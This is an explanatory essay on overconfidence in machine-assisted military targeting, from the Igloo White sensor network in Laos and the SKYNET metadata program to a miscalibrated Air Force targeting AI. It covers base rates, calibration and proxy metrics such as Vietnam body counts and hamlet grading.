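# Overconfidence in machine intelligence: lessons from past data-driven targeting programs

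## How targeting works and what machines were expected to add

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, attack it and judge the result. Since the 1960s, armed forces, especially those of the United States, have added sensors, databases and computer analysis to this process, expecting machines to find enemies that soldiers and pilots could not see. Several of the resulting programs reported large successes that independent checks did not support. Their record matters again because machine-learning software now does some of the same work, faster and on far more data, and its users still need a way to know when it is wrong.

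### One truck, five steps

The targeting cycle is the repeated sequence of finding a target, confirming it, deciding to strike, striking and assessing the result. A plan that American scientists drew up in the summer of 1966 illustrates the cycle. It was designed to stop supply trucks traveling at night through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and footpaths through which North Vietnam supplied the war in the South. Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966), in *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, assumed convoys of about ten trucks, each carrying about two tons and traveling at 5 to 10 miles an hour.

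To find trucks, aircraft would drop acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, about a mile apart along every usable road. Each sensor could pick up a truck at roughly 2,000 feet, so a slow convoy would stay within range of one for several minutes and then come within range of the next. A patrol plane would receive the signals around the clock.

Confirming the target means ruling out other explanations for the noise. The crew of the patrol plane would compare signals from neighboring sensors and, where possible, scan the road for warm engines with infrared equipment. The scientists already wanted later versions to automate part of this work. They proposed pattern recognition, possibly on computers at a ground station, to separate real traffic from background noise and deliberate deception.

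When deciding whether to strike, a person weighs the target's value, who may be nearby, and other uses for the aircraft. A machine can make recommendations by ranking targets. The 1966 design left little to weigh, since its rule was "All detected targets are struck" and the planners believed the area was very thinly populated. A fighter-bomber would then fly to coordinates from the patrol plane and scatter cluster bomblets over a stretch of road. It needed area weapons because the sensors could locate a convoy only to within about a kilometer, and the planners assumed that the pilot would not see the trucks.

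The remaining step is battle damage assessment, which means estimating what a strike hit and what effect it had. Machines can help with this too, for instance by comparing photographs from before and after. Deitchman and colleagues planned regular aerial photography, but mainly to spot new roads and any shift from trucks to porters. They worked out the earlier steps down to the number of flights per month, but they wrote that the solution to the problem of finding out whether the barrier succeeded "is not easy".

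Yet only this last step can tell the people running the system whether the earlier ones were right. Suppose thunder sets off two sensors in a row. The crew reads a convoy, an officer sends an aircraft, the aircraft bombs an empty road, and up to that moment everything has gone according to plan. Confirmation catches some such errors, but it compares one indirect sign with another. Somebody still has to find out what was on the road, and the evidence has to come from outside the chain. If an assessor credits the strike with ten trucks because the sensors went quiet afterwards, the assessment merely repeats the original detection. (Silence fits ten burnt trucks, ten parked trucks and no trucks at all.)

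Even a perfect assessment covers only the places that aircraft attacked. It misses trucks that no sensor detected, so the trucks that got through need a separate count further down the road. Assessments are also seldom perfect. *Igloo White* (2004), Air & Space Forces Magazine's short history of the Laos campaign, reports that the officers who ran operations tended to claim too much and that intelligence analysts tended to validate too little.

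### Ground truth, calibration and overconfidence

Ground truth is what was actually there or what actually happened, as established by evidence independent of the system being judged. For a truck, it might be a wreck that a patrol reached on foot or an observer's count of passing vehicles. Such evidence is scarce in wartime. The scientists of 1966 faced this problem before anyone had built anything. Briefers gave them conflicting accounts of whether trucks drove with their lights on and whether supplies came through Cambodia. They ended up designing for 30 to 300 tons of supplies a day moving by truck.

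Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If software attaches a confidence score *p* to each detection, it is well calibrated when, for every value of *p*,

$$P(\text{real truck} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

If a system is well calibrated, about 180 of 200 detections with a score of 0.9 should turn out to be trucks. If ground checks find only 120, the true rate is 0.6 and the score overstates it by 0.3. Only ground checks can reveal this error, because the screen shows 0.9 either way. Good calibration isn't enough to make a system useful. If three in ten noises come from trucks, software that gave every noise a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which one to bomb.

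Overconfidence is belief in a system's output that exceeds what its real accuracy warrants. It can occur in the machine's confidence score, the operator's reliance or the institution's belief, and the three can easily differ. The score is a number that software prints, and the sum above measures its error. Reliance is what an operator does with that number. An officer with forty detections to clear in an hour may approve everything above 0.6 without checking further, which treats a 60 percent chance as a certainty even if the score is perfectly calibrated. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, is one form of this.) The institution's belief shows in budgets, briefings and plans. A headquarters that deploys fewer troops because it counts on stopping a third of the traffic is risking lives on a figure that its operators may never have seen.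 Recalibrating the software would correct the score but would not change the officer's habits or the headquarters' plans.

The acoustic sensors in the 1960s design transmitted whenever a noise was loud enough and gave no confidence score, so any overconfidence in them had to come from people.

### What the advocates promised

Institutions often come to believe in equipment before it works, because of the case its advocates make. By the spring of 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam and wanted another way to cut the flow of men and supplies. The scientists who offered to help him worked through the Jason Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which brought university researchers into short defense studies. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, records that McNamara asked them to evaluate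 a barrier against infiltration, and that research and development began before he received their reports. Deitchman recalls in *An Insider's Account* that he and five of the Jason scientists devised the basic technical scheme in a single afternoon.

The planners offered McNamara a barrier that might be largely working about a year after a decision to go ahead and would cost perhaps $800 million a year to operate. It would detect moving targets on the roads and well-used trails with a probability close to 1 and kill about 30 percent of them. The planners assumed nine ten-truck convoys a day, so the barrier would destroy 27 of 90 trucks daily, and they presumed that the enemy would not keep sending trucks through with such losses.

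Both probabilities were design goals rather than measurements, and neither accounted for countermeasures. Deitchman and colleagues acknowledged this. They feared that the North Vietnamese might learn to cope within months, and described themselves as "pitting a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings". They also expected it to be hard to tell whether the barrier worked. An enemy force of about 100,000 that received 5,000 men a month would take 20 months to replace itself, so even a complete cutoff might have no visible effect for a long time, and stockpiles of unknown size would further hide the effect. They thought the effect on trucks would be easier to assess and recommended counting them before and after the barrier went in.

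It is a careful document, probably better hedged than most of what followed it, but it has one notable gap. In discussing how to monitor the barrier, the scientists said it could fail by working so slowly that Washington lost patience, or because the enemy built up other routes without anyone noticing in time. They did not list the possibility that the barrier would achieve little while its operators reported that it was doing well.

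McNamara put a general in charge of building the barrier in September 1966, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the study. The part in Laos became the Igloo White sensor network. William Westmoreland, who then commanded US forces in Vietnam, thought the plan "a noble idea" but "also highly theoretical", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Three years later, Westmoreland was Chief of Staff of the Army and hoped for much more. In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, a speech that the Congressional Record reprinted in October 1969, he predicted that enemy forces would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" through data links, computer-assisted intelligence and automated fire control. He expected the chance of a kill with the first round to approach certainty, and thought the Army was no more than ten years from "the automated battlefield".

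His reasoning started from a real problem in Vietnam. The Army had plenty of firepower and helicopters but could not find the enemy, and it used more and more of its infantry to search. He argued that if sensors could track an enemy continuously and weapons could strike at once, the Army would have less need for large forces to pin that enemy in place. He anticipated the objection that infantry in Vietnam still bore the brunt of the fighting, and replied that only a few visionaries had at first seen real use in the tank. But the tank was a success, and many other weapons have failed.

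Westmoreland divided the Army's job into finding the enemy, destroying the enemy, and supporting the forces that do both. He did not list checking what they had destroyed as a separate task. The infantry whom sensors would spare were also the people best placed to walk up to a target afterwards and look. Confidence in the sensors had spread by 1971, when an Air Force officer told *Armed Forces Journal* that the enemy used to have nightfall and trees to hide under, and added, "Now he has nothing."

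Admiral William Owens, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, promised more than either, because he expected technology to solve the assessment problem as well. In his introduction to Johnson and Libicki's 1995 essay collection, *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, he described a "system of systems". Sensors would watch a wide area in all weathers, computers and communications would turn their data into an understanding of the battle and assign missions, and precise weapons would carry out those missions. US forces would then know the effects of their actions "with far more fidelity, far earlier than anything we have experienced to date", and proper assessment of each strike would make the next one more effective.

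Some of Owens's critics cited the "fog and friction" of war, a phrase that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz and refers to the uncertainty of battle and the way plans go wrong in it. Owens agreed that conflict would stay chaotic and wrote that his system "does not promise perfection", only enough of a reduction in fog to give the United States a radically better edge. He also said that the idea needed much more analysis before anyone could call it right or wrong.

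The claim became bolder in Owens's 2000 book, *Lifting the Fog of War*, or at least readers took it that way. Schrage (2001), in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, treated the title phrase as the book's theme. A Publishers Weekly review, also titled *Lifting the Fog of War*, found Owens optimistic about eliminating fog and friction, rather than only reducing them.

Official doctrine moved the same way. In *Crack in the Foundation*, Herbert McMaster (2003), then a lieutenant colonel at the US Army War College, quotes one of the definitions in circulation, which credited "dominant battlespace knowledge" with the ability to predict near-term enemy actions and combat outcomes "with a very high degree of confidence". McMaster thought history and recent wars showed that such confidence was unjustified. He called near-certainty in future war "a dangerous fallacy" and objected that the Pentagon was already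 basing spending decisions on it. The planning papers he examined described future enemies as adaptive and hard to predict, then assumed without explanation that American forces would win the contest for information against them.

McMaster credited the technology with providing a clear picture of friendly forces during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and with allowing faster action on intelligence. But a clear picture of friendly forces is weak evidence that the technology can locate the enemy as well, because friendly units want their headquarters to know where they are.

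AI decision support is software that uses machine learning to detect, rank or recommend targets while a person formally decides. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, such software can merge data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications, recognize vehicles and weapons in images, and rank possible courses of action. A system of this kind, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, could pick the truck out of drone video, match it with other reports and put it on a list for an officer to approve.

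## What a detection shows and what it does not

A detection is a report that something has set off a sensor or that data match a pattern associated with targets. An identification is a conclusion about what was detected. When the ground shakes beside a road in Laos and a buried sensor transmits, that is a detection. "Three trucks heading south" is an identification, and "three North Vietnamese army trucks" is a stronger one that needs more evidence. A justified decision to strike needs still more, because the officer also has to weigh the target's value, who is nearby, and how likely the identification is to be wrong.

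Igloo White was a sensor network that the United States operated in Laos from December 1967 until the end of 1972. It turned vibrations into bombing coordinates, and the people running it had to add an assumption at almost every step. By Nalty's figures, it cost about $2 billion to set up and at least as much to operate. The sensors themselves were cheap. The most widely used seismic type cost $619 in 1972.

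### From a vibration to a strike zone

Aircraft dropped two main kinds of sensor. Seismic sensors lodged nose-first in the soil and detected vibration. Acoustic sensors hung from trees by their parachutes or stuck in the ground, and detected sound. Analysts had to infer from the vibration or sound that a truck was present. Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals also set off the seismic sensors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, frogs were especially troublesome, and separating false alarms from traffic was harder than detecting the traffic. Acoustic sensors picked up sounds from every direction up to a kilometer away, so an analyst who did not know the terrain and the roads might be unable to locate the source.

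In 1971 the Air Force tried a sensor that responded to radio pulses from the ignition of gasoline engines, which animals cannot produce. Task Force Alpha, the unit that ran the network, dropped 44 of these sensors beside older ones that it already considered reliable. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of a 1971 Air Force report, states that about 80 percent of the detections matched truck movements that the older sensors had picked up. In another 12 percent the engine sensor did not respond, which analysts attributed to diesel vehicles. They attributed the remaining 8 percent to weather and lightning. These explanations are plausible, but the test compared sensors only with other sensors, so it could not distinguish a diesel truck from a false alarm by an older sensor.

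Analysts also had to know where each sensor was. Caine (1970), in *IGLOO WHITE, July 1968–December 1969*, an Air Force report from the middle of the program, describes how a fighter flew straight and level at 550 knots while a camera photographed the ground at the moment the sensor was released. Staff used the photographs and the sensor's ballistics to work out where it had landed to within about 40 to 60 meters. That was accurate enough for counting trucks on a known road but less suitable for bombing the source of a sound, particularly as the standard maps of southern Laos contained errors of several thousand meters. In 1972, according to Nalty, technicians trying to find the generators that powered missile batteries picked up a distant sound and judged it to be a generator. Aircraft bombed the coordinates within minutes and destroyed a sensor.

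The signals were too weak to reach the ground station, so aircraft circling at 16,000 to 18,000 feet relayed them to Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. The relay lost 40 to 60 percent of the data in the early months and about 17 percent by early 1969. Several times in 1968 the sensors seemed to go quiet, and investigators eventually traced the lulls to American aircraft that were jamming enemy radar in support of B-52 raids. An analyst who took a quiet screen to mean an empty road on those nights would have been wrong and could not have discovered the error from the screen.

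At Nakhon Phanom, IBM computers sorted the signals and produced a printout every five minutes. The printout rated the activity each sensor had picked up in each minute with a number up to six. If a technician had listened to the sound, a letter replaced the number (T for truck, A for aircraft, V for voices). The analyst looked for activity that moved along a string of sensors at the pace of a vehicle. This was a sensible way to screen out weather, since rain does not usually set off sensors one after another at that pace. The analyst then used the pattern to estimate the number of trucks, their direction and their speed.

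The speed estimate used simple arithmetic. If two sensors are a distance *d* apart and respond Δ*t* apart, and the chosen strike point lies a distance *D* beyond the second sensor, then

$$v = \frac{d}{\Delta t}, \qquad t_{\text{arrival}} = \frac{D}{v}$$

Suppose the printout shows a convoy triggering one sensor and, eight minutes later, another a mile down the road. That implies a speed of 7.5 miles an hour, so the convoy should reach a point three miles further on in 24 minutes. But the printout grouped activity by the minute, so the true interval could be from seven to nine minutes, and the arrival time from 21 to 27. At that speed a truck covers 660 feet a minute, so an error of three minutes puts it about 2,000 feet from where the planners expect it. Longer strings of sensors reduced this error, but the prediction still assumed that the trucks would keep going at the same speed on the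 same road.

From November 1969 the Air Force used such predictions to direct night strikes in an operation called Commando Bolt. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer sat at Nakhon Phanom in front of screens that showed the road, the sensors and preselected aiming points. A line called the "worm" moved along the road at the computed speed, and the officers called in aircraft to arrive when it reached an aiming point. The aircraft generally dropped cluster weapons that covered about 3,000 feet of road and 1,100 feet on either side. Brigadier General William Evans, who handled sensor matters for the Air Force, gave the reason at a Pentagon briefing in 1971: "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets".

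The crews often could not see the results either. Caine reports that nobody observed the outcome of 64 percent of the strikes by Commando Bolt's jets through mid-January 1970, mainly because of the weather. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force in 1972, doubted that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck.

### How often a truck was there

Between December 1967 and March 1968, during the system's trial, staff at Nakhon Phanom nominated 4,665 possible targets. Roughly half were never checked from the air, because of bad weather, a shortage of aircraft or more urgent fighting elsewhere. Aircrews verified 547, which is 12 percent of all nominations and about a quarter of those that could have been checked. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because fog, cloud and jungle hid real convoys, and some crews arrived after another aircraft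 had already attacked. The share of nominations that were real targets could therefore lie anywhere in a very wide range, and the officers who read the printouts had no means of narrowing it.

Later evidence was more favorable. The Seventh Air Force, which directed the strikes, compared the analysts' truck counts with what airborne controllers saw. It concluded in November 1969 that the two were very close, with a slight tendency to overcount large convoys. The analysts could evidently read a convoy from a printout. But counts could be compared only for convoys that a controller had found, so the comparison provides little evidence about false alarms and none about trucks that passed no sensor.

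A ten-day test in January 1970 came closer to a proper check. Observation planes carried portable receivers, so a crew could pick up a signal, fly straight to the road and search it with a night-vision device. The crews recorded 402 activations, which formed 31 sequences that looked like truck movements. They or other observers investigated 15 of the sequences and sighted 31 trucks. The published tally gives only the total number of trucks sighted, so we can't tell how many of the 15 investigations found no trucks. The Air Force decided against fitting the receivers widely, partly because equipping the fleet would have cost about $300,000 and partly because the navigator was already busy searching for trucks.

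Task Force Alpha had previously used acoustic sensors to choose areas for photography or a visual search, then requested strikes on what the search found. By July 1971 it was moving to a new scheme that let it request strikes based on the sounds alone, without a separate identification step. By the time of the 1971 report, the scheme had produced 40 assessments of activity and two strikes, with unknown results.

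### Roads without sensors

Sensors could cover only roads that somebody had already found. According to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, strings of sensors covered 3.5 percent of the motorable routes in Laos in 1971. Such low coverage matters mainly when traffic can take another route, since one string across a mountain pass can count everything that goes through. Nalty writes that routine surveillance uncovered unsuspected parts of the network every dry season, and that the network may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails. At the height of the bombing, the North Vietnamese were adding a mile or two of new road a day.

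Soldiers on foot were harder to find than trucks. The original plan relied on tiny mines that would pop underfoot and trigger the acoustic sensors, but humidity ruined the explosive. To demonstrate this, one colonel drove a staff car over a patch of the mines, and none went off. Until late 1971, the center also knew too little about the footpaths to plan a systematic attack on them.

Accounts differ on how much these gaps mattered. Air & Space Forces Magazine states that the North Vietnamese tanks that appeared in South Vietnam in 1972 had come all the way down the trail undetected. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that sensors had picked up unusual traffic before the invasion that spring, but he conceded that the size and frequency of the convoys had not revealed the enemy's switch from infiltration to open attack. If he was right, the system's users misjudged the purpose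 of movement that it had detected.

General Lucius Clay, the commander of Pacific Air Forces, raised a different limit in late 1972, when American officials were discussing whether sensors could help police a cease-fire. He objected that they could not "distinguish between friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic" in the area. Clay was talking about a truce, but the wartime sensors were much the same. During the war, commanders had not needed sensors to make this distinction because they could treat any truck on those roads as North Vietnamese. That assumption was probably right for most trucks in that part of Laos, but it came from knowledge of the region and would fail on a road that farmers and buses also use.

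### Why the sensors worked at Khe Sanh

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded Khe Sanh, a US Marine base in the northwestern corner of South Vietnam, and the US military diverted sensors from the infiltration trails to help defend it. The sensors worked well there. Marines credited sensor data with guiding an artillery barrage that broke up a night attack on a hilltop outpost. Colonel David Lownds, who commanded the base, thought the sensors had let his men find and break up enemy forces before they could launch a decisive attack, but he also said they were no "panacea".

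At Khe Sanh, by contrast, the attackers had to come to the base over ground the defenders knew, so the sensors had only a small area to cover. Almost anyone moving toward the perimeter at night was probably an enemy soldier. The defenders did not need an exact position, since artillery could shell an assembly area. They also needed to estimate the number of men only to the nearest hundred, which was about the best the sensors could provide.

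The defenders also had other evidence. *SIGINT and the Khe Sanh Campaign* reports that Lownds had early warning from intercepted enemy communications, and that other intelligence sources confirmed his prediction from them that Khe Sanh was the objective. HistoryNet describes an intelligence section that used hundreds of sensors alongside reports from several headquarters, and that knew from earlier sieges how the North Vietnamese were likely to proceed. The marines also found out quickly if they had missed something, whereas a truck that slipped past a sensor in Laos did nothing to reveal the error. Part of the force in that same night attack apparently turned aside, crossed ground that had no sensors and stormed another position, which the defenders held only after savage fighting.

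Even at Khe Sanh, the sensors could not measure what the shelling achieved. The defenders' own bombs and shells also set off so many sensors that the analysts could not log every signal. Seymour Deitchman, one of the barrier's original planners, visited Nakhon Phanom during the siege and warned that the enemy could still go around the sensors. The Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief feared that success at Khe Sanh would lead people to overestimate how well sensors could find troops.

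A later battle supports him. In 1972 Task Force Alpha planted more than 700 sensors around Hue and Quang Tri, at a cost of $5.2 million, to locate North Vietnamese artillery by timing the sound of its guns. The sensors contributed to 204 air strikes, but the unit could not prove that their data had led to the destruction of any gun. Having the enemy close by was evidently not enough. It is much easier to notice several hundred men approaching a known place than to pinpoint one gun in the noise of a battle.

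### The arithmetic of rare targets

Part of the difference between Khe Sanh and the trail comes down to the base rate, the share of real targets among everything a system examines. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real targets that the system catches and *f* for its false positive rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real targets, is then

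$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

A system that catches 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of non-targets can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags if targets are rare. If 1 object in 1,000 is a target, then 100,000 objects include 100 targets, of which the system flags 90, and 99,900 non-targets, of which it flags 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8 percent, are correct, though the system could truthfully be advertised as wrong about only 1 percent of non-targets. If 1 object in 10 is a target, about 91 percent of the same system's flags are correct.

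Task Force Alpha saw this effect in 1971, when it was using remote-controlled microphones to look for truck parks. The microphones detected trucks 6 percent of the time when technicians switched them on at random, but confirmed trucks 50 percent of the time when technicians waited for a nearby engine sensor to go off first. The rate rose because trucks were more likely to be there after the sensor had gone off, not because the microphones had improved.

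A second check can therefore remove most of the false alarms from the first. If a different sensor with the same error rates examines the 1,089 flagged objects, it will flag 81 of the 90 targets and about 10 of the 999 non-targets, raising precision from 8 to 89 percent. But this works only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. Thunder that sets off one seismic sensor will probably set off another nearby, so the second alarm adds almost no information.

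The same arithmetic applies to searches for people. In 2015 The Intercept published slides from the US National Security Agency about SKYNET, a program that searched phone records in Pakistan for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. The program scored about 55 million phone users on their travel and calling habits. It used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules. The slides give a false positive rate of 0.18 percent for one version and 0.008 percent for another with more training data. Both rates are for a setting at which the program misses half of the real couriers.

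In a population of 55 million, a false positive rate of 0.18 percent means 99,000 people wrongly flagged, and a rate of 0.008 percent means 4,400. The number of real couriers is not public. If there were 1,000, the better version would flag 500 of them along with the 4,400 others, so about 10 percent of its flags would be correct. For the other version, about 0.5 percent would be correct. There would have to be 8,800 couriers in Pakistan for half of the better version's flags to be correct.

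The published rates are unreliable. The agency had only seven known couriers to learn from, and it tested the method by training it on six and checking whether it could find the seventh. The statistician Patrick Ball, quoted by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup in Ars Technica in 2016, thought that so few cases could not support a sound estimate of accuracy.

One of the highest-scoring people was Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, whom the slides labeled a member of al-Qaeda. He denied it. His job involved traveling to meet militants and interviewing their leaders, so his phone moved like a courier's. The result may have been correct as a detection of unusual travel and contacts, but it was wrong to identify him as a member of al-Qaeda on that basis.

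How the agency used the scores is much less clear. Grothoff and Porup suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins correctly replied in the Guardian that the slides contained no evidence of this. They show a ranked list and discuss how many people near the top the agency was already monitoring, which fits a tool for choosing whom to investigate. An analyst who looks only at the top 100 names also uses a much stricter threshold than the one that produced the 4,400. However, Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2014 that the United States killed people based on metadata, the records of who called whom, when and from where. No public document connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Killing anyone on the basis of a method with 10 percent precision would be indefensible, although that precision could be very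 useful for deciding whom to investigate.

### A score of 90 percent

An Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021 shows how far a program's confidence score can be from its actual accuracy. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, testers first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

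The score therefore overstated the true rate by about 0.65. Simpson gave only rough figures and did not say how many images the test used or exactly what counted as right, so his figures cannot be generalized to other military software. But the mechanism is well understood. A program computes its score from patterns it learned in training. If the camera angle changes, those patterns may no longer indicate what they did in training, and the score need not match how often the program is right.

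A change in the base rate can make a program's scores just as unreliable, even if every image looks familiar. Suppose testers calibrate a program on images, half of which contain a missile, and it gives one image a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one that a missile is present. If the Air Force then uses the program over a region where 1 image in 1,000 contains a missile, the correct probability for the same image is about 0.9 percent, but the program will still display 0.9 unless someone adjusts it.

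Developers increasingly supplement scarce pictures of enemy weapons with synthetic ones, which can supply missing angles. Image classifiers in general have also become better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), by Matthias Minderer and colleagues, tested classifiers on standard collections of photographs. It found that several newer designs gave more accurate confidence scores than earlier ones, and that their scores deteriorated less when the images differed from the training data. The Air Force does not appear to have published a repeat of its test with the two missile sensors.

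## Proxy metrics in place of military effect

Even if every detection is correct and every strike hits, the commander still doesn't know whether the bombing has achieved its purpose of leaving an enemy army short of ammunition, because no sensor measures that. Staffs therefore use proxy metrics, which are quantities they can easily see and count, in place of the effect that matters.

Armies can hardly avoid proxy metrics. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the Vietnam War, argues that American reliance on statistics was perhaps inevitable because a guerrilla war offers few captured cities by which to judge progress. The chapter also contains examples of three different ways a proxy can fail.

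### Weak ties, pressure and falsification

Some proxies were never closely tied to the goal. In the early 1960s, American officials counted the fortified villages they had helped to build and the goods they had delivered. The figures were fairly accurate, but they measured what the United States and South Vietnam put into the war, so they could all rise while the insurgents grew stronger.

In other cases a metric tracks military effect until people come under pressure to raise it. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. Searching boats is a reasonable way to find smugglers. But a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols recalled that the demand for more searches drew his vessels to crowded fishing grounds, where crews could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more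 likely to meet the enemy. This could happen without anyone lying, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) gives the law in its usual form as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is too strong, since many measures keep some value under pressure, depending on how easily people can raise the number without getting closer to the goal.

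People can also falsify the number. South Vietnamese commanders listed soldiers who did not exist and pocketed their pay. General Westmoreland guessed that such "ghosts" might make up 10 percent of the army's nominal strength, while John Paul Vann, another American officer, put it at 20 percent.

An audit would have caught the ghosts, but it would have confirmed that the patrols had searched the fishing boats and that the fortified villages existed.

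### Disappointment without cheating

Even an honest proxy with no pressure on it will mislead people who use it to pick winners. Let *V* be the true value of something, such as a unit's real contribution in a month, and let the score *S* be that value plus an independent random error *E*. Suppose that *V* and *E* both follow bell curves (normal distributions) with the same variance, that *V* has an average of *μ*, and that the errors average zero. Then

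$$S = V + E, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - \mu)$$

So, on average, only half of a score's excess over the mean is real. If a score is 20 points above the mean, those points are the sum of a true deviation and an accidental one. Since both come from the same bell curve, each accounts for ten points on average. If their variances differ, the real share of the excess is the true variance divided by the sum of the two variances. When the noise variance is three times the true variance, only a quarter of the excess is real.

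Suppose a headquarters scores 100 units whose true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 85 on average, but the unit that earned it will have a true value of only about 68. Choosing that unit is still sensible, since 68 is far above 50, but the headquarters would be wrong to expect a value of 85. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse. It grows with the number of candidates, because a longer list is more likely to include a large positive error. Real errors are often worse than the formula assumes, since they may depend on the true value or have an average other than zero.

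### The body count

American statistics on Vietnam were at first good enough to show that the war was going badly. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau reached that conclusion using the kind of figures that Secretary McNamara trusted. According to *The War in Numbers*, he was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure that it did not happen again. By December he had admitted that the bureau was right.

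As American troops arrived in large numbers, the count of enemy dead became one of the most important figures. The United States never permitted its army to invade North Vietnam or Laos on a large scale, so commanders hoped to win by attrition. If the communists lost people faster than they could replace them, their forces in the South would shrink until they saw no chance of winning. Soldiers counted bodies after a fight and reported the number to their superiors. For every 100 known dead, the American headquarters in Saigon added 28 to account for those who would die of their wounds or never fight again. By 1967 it was adding 35, so a report of 200 bodies was counted as a loss of 270.

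Officers who reported low body counts damaged their chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and commanded US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, remembered callers on the radio asking for a body count after a battle. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would give them a number such as 250 to get rid of them.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, promising them anonymity. War Room's *Post-War Truth Telling* recounts that 64 percent replied. Of the respondents, 61 percent called the body counts "often inflated", and 55 percent considered the kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress. In a reply reprinted in History News Network's *In Praise of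 Douglas Kinnard*, one general wrote that many commanders filed false reports "to prevent their own relief". The survey collected opinions after the fact, and generals with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. It also can't show how large the inflation was. But the respondents had run the units that produced these numbers, and most of them distrusted the figures, at least in hindsight.

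The total body count may not have been too high, even though some of the deaths in it were invented. *The War in Numbers* argues that more than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where nobody could count them. Shells and bombs killed many in places that no patrol visited, disease killed others, and retreating units carried off their dead. These uncounted deaths may have equaled or outnumbered the invented ones. Even if the total was about right, it was right by accident, and it was still a bad guide to which tactics were working, because the invented and uncounted deaths did not belong to the same battles.

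An essay on the website War on the Rocks defends the body count more directly. It argues that much of the American effort went into fighting large, organized units, whose losses were worth knowing. In its view, the serious error was underestimating how many casualties the communists would accept and how well they could limit them by refusing battle. The essay is probably right about the largest error. If so, the fault lay in the theory that linked dead soldiers to victory rather than in the reporting, and even a perfectly honest count would not have corrected that theory.

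Attrition also requires an estimate of enemy strength, and commanders wanted that estimate to be low. In the summer of 1967, even the lowest defensible estimates put communist personnel in the South at well over 400,000, while the official total, which the press already had, was 297,000. The headquarters' intelligence chief told his officers that the headquarters would not accept a higher figure. In October the headquarters dropped the militias and political workers from the total, which fell to about 236,000. It also undercounted North Vietnamese regulars. It listed 55,744 of them in the South on January 31, 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, but by July it had raised its figure for that January to 93,501. If the buildup had been acknowledged earlier, people might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

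### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States introduced in 1967, came closer to measuring what mattered, which was how far the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside. Its first report covered 11,830 hamlets, the settlements that make up a Vietnamese village. In a hamlet graded A, the government had all but eliminated the insurgents and was providing schools, health care and economic opportunity. Hamlets graded B or C were under reasonably secure government control but had weaker services and perhaps some insurgents. In a D hamlet the insurgents had a significant presence at night, and in an E hamlet they dominated the night and government programs had little effect even by day. A further category, VC (Viet Cong), covered hamlets that the insurgents openly controlled.

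Every month, the American adviser in each district used a worksheet to grade hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. A hamlet's overall grade was the average of those 18 grades. The adviser might have dozens of hamlets to grade and relied on Vietnamese officials for much of what he knew. *The War in Numbers* identifies career pressure as by far the most important source of bias. Both the American and the Vietnamese officers who could influence the grades stood to gain if their area seemed to be improving. The government also might not recognize that a hamlet existed if insurgents completely controlled it, so the worst places were the most likely to go ungraded.

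After the 1970 revision, advisers no longer assigned the grade themselves. They answered monthly and quarterly multiple-choice questions about more observable matters, such as recent enemy activity near the hamlet, and a computer in Saigon combined the answers using weights the advisers did not see. An adviser could still slant his answers, but it was harder to produce a particular grade without knowing how each answer affected it. Advisers still had the same informants, however, and the same reasons to want good news.

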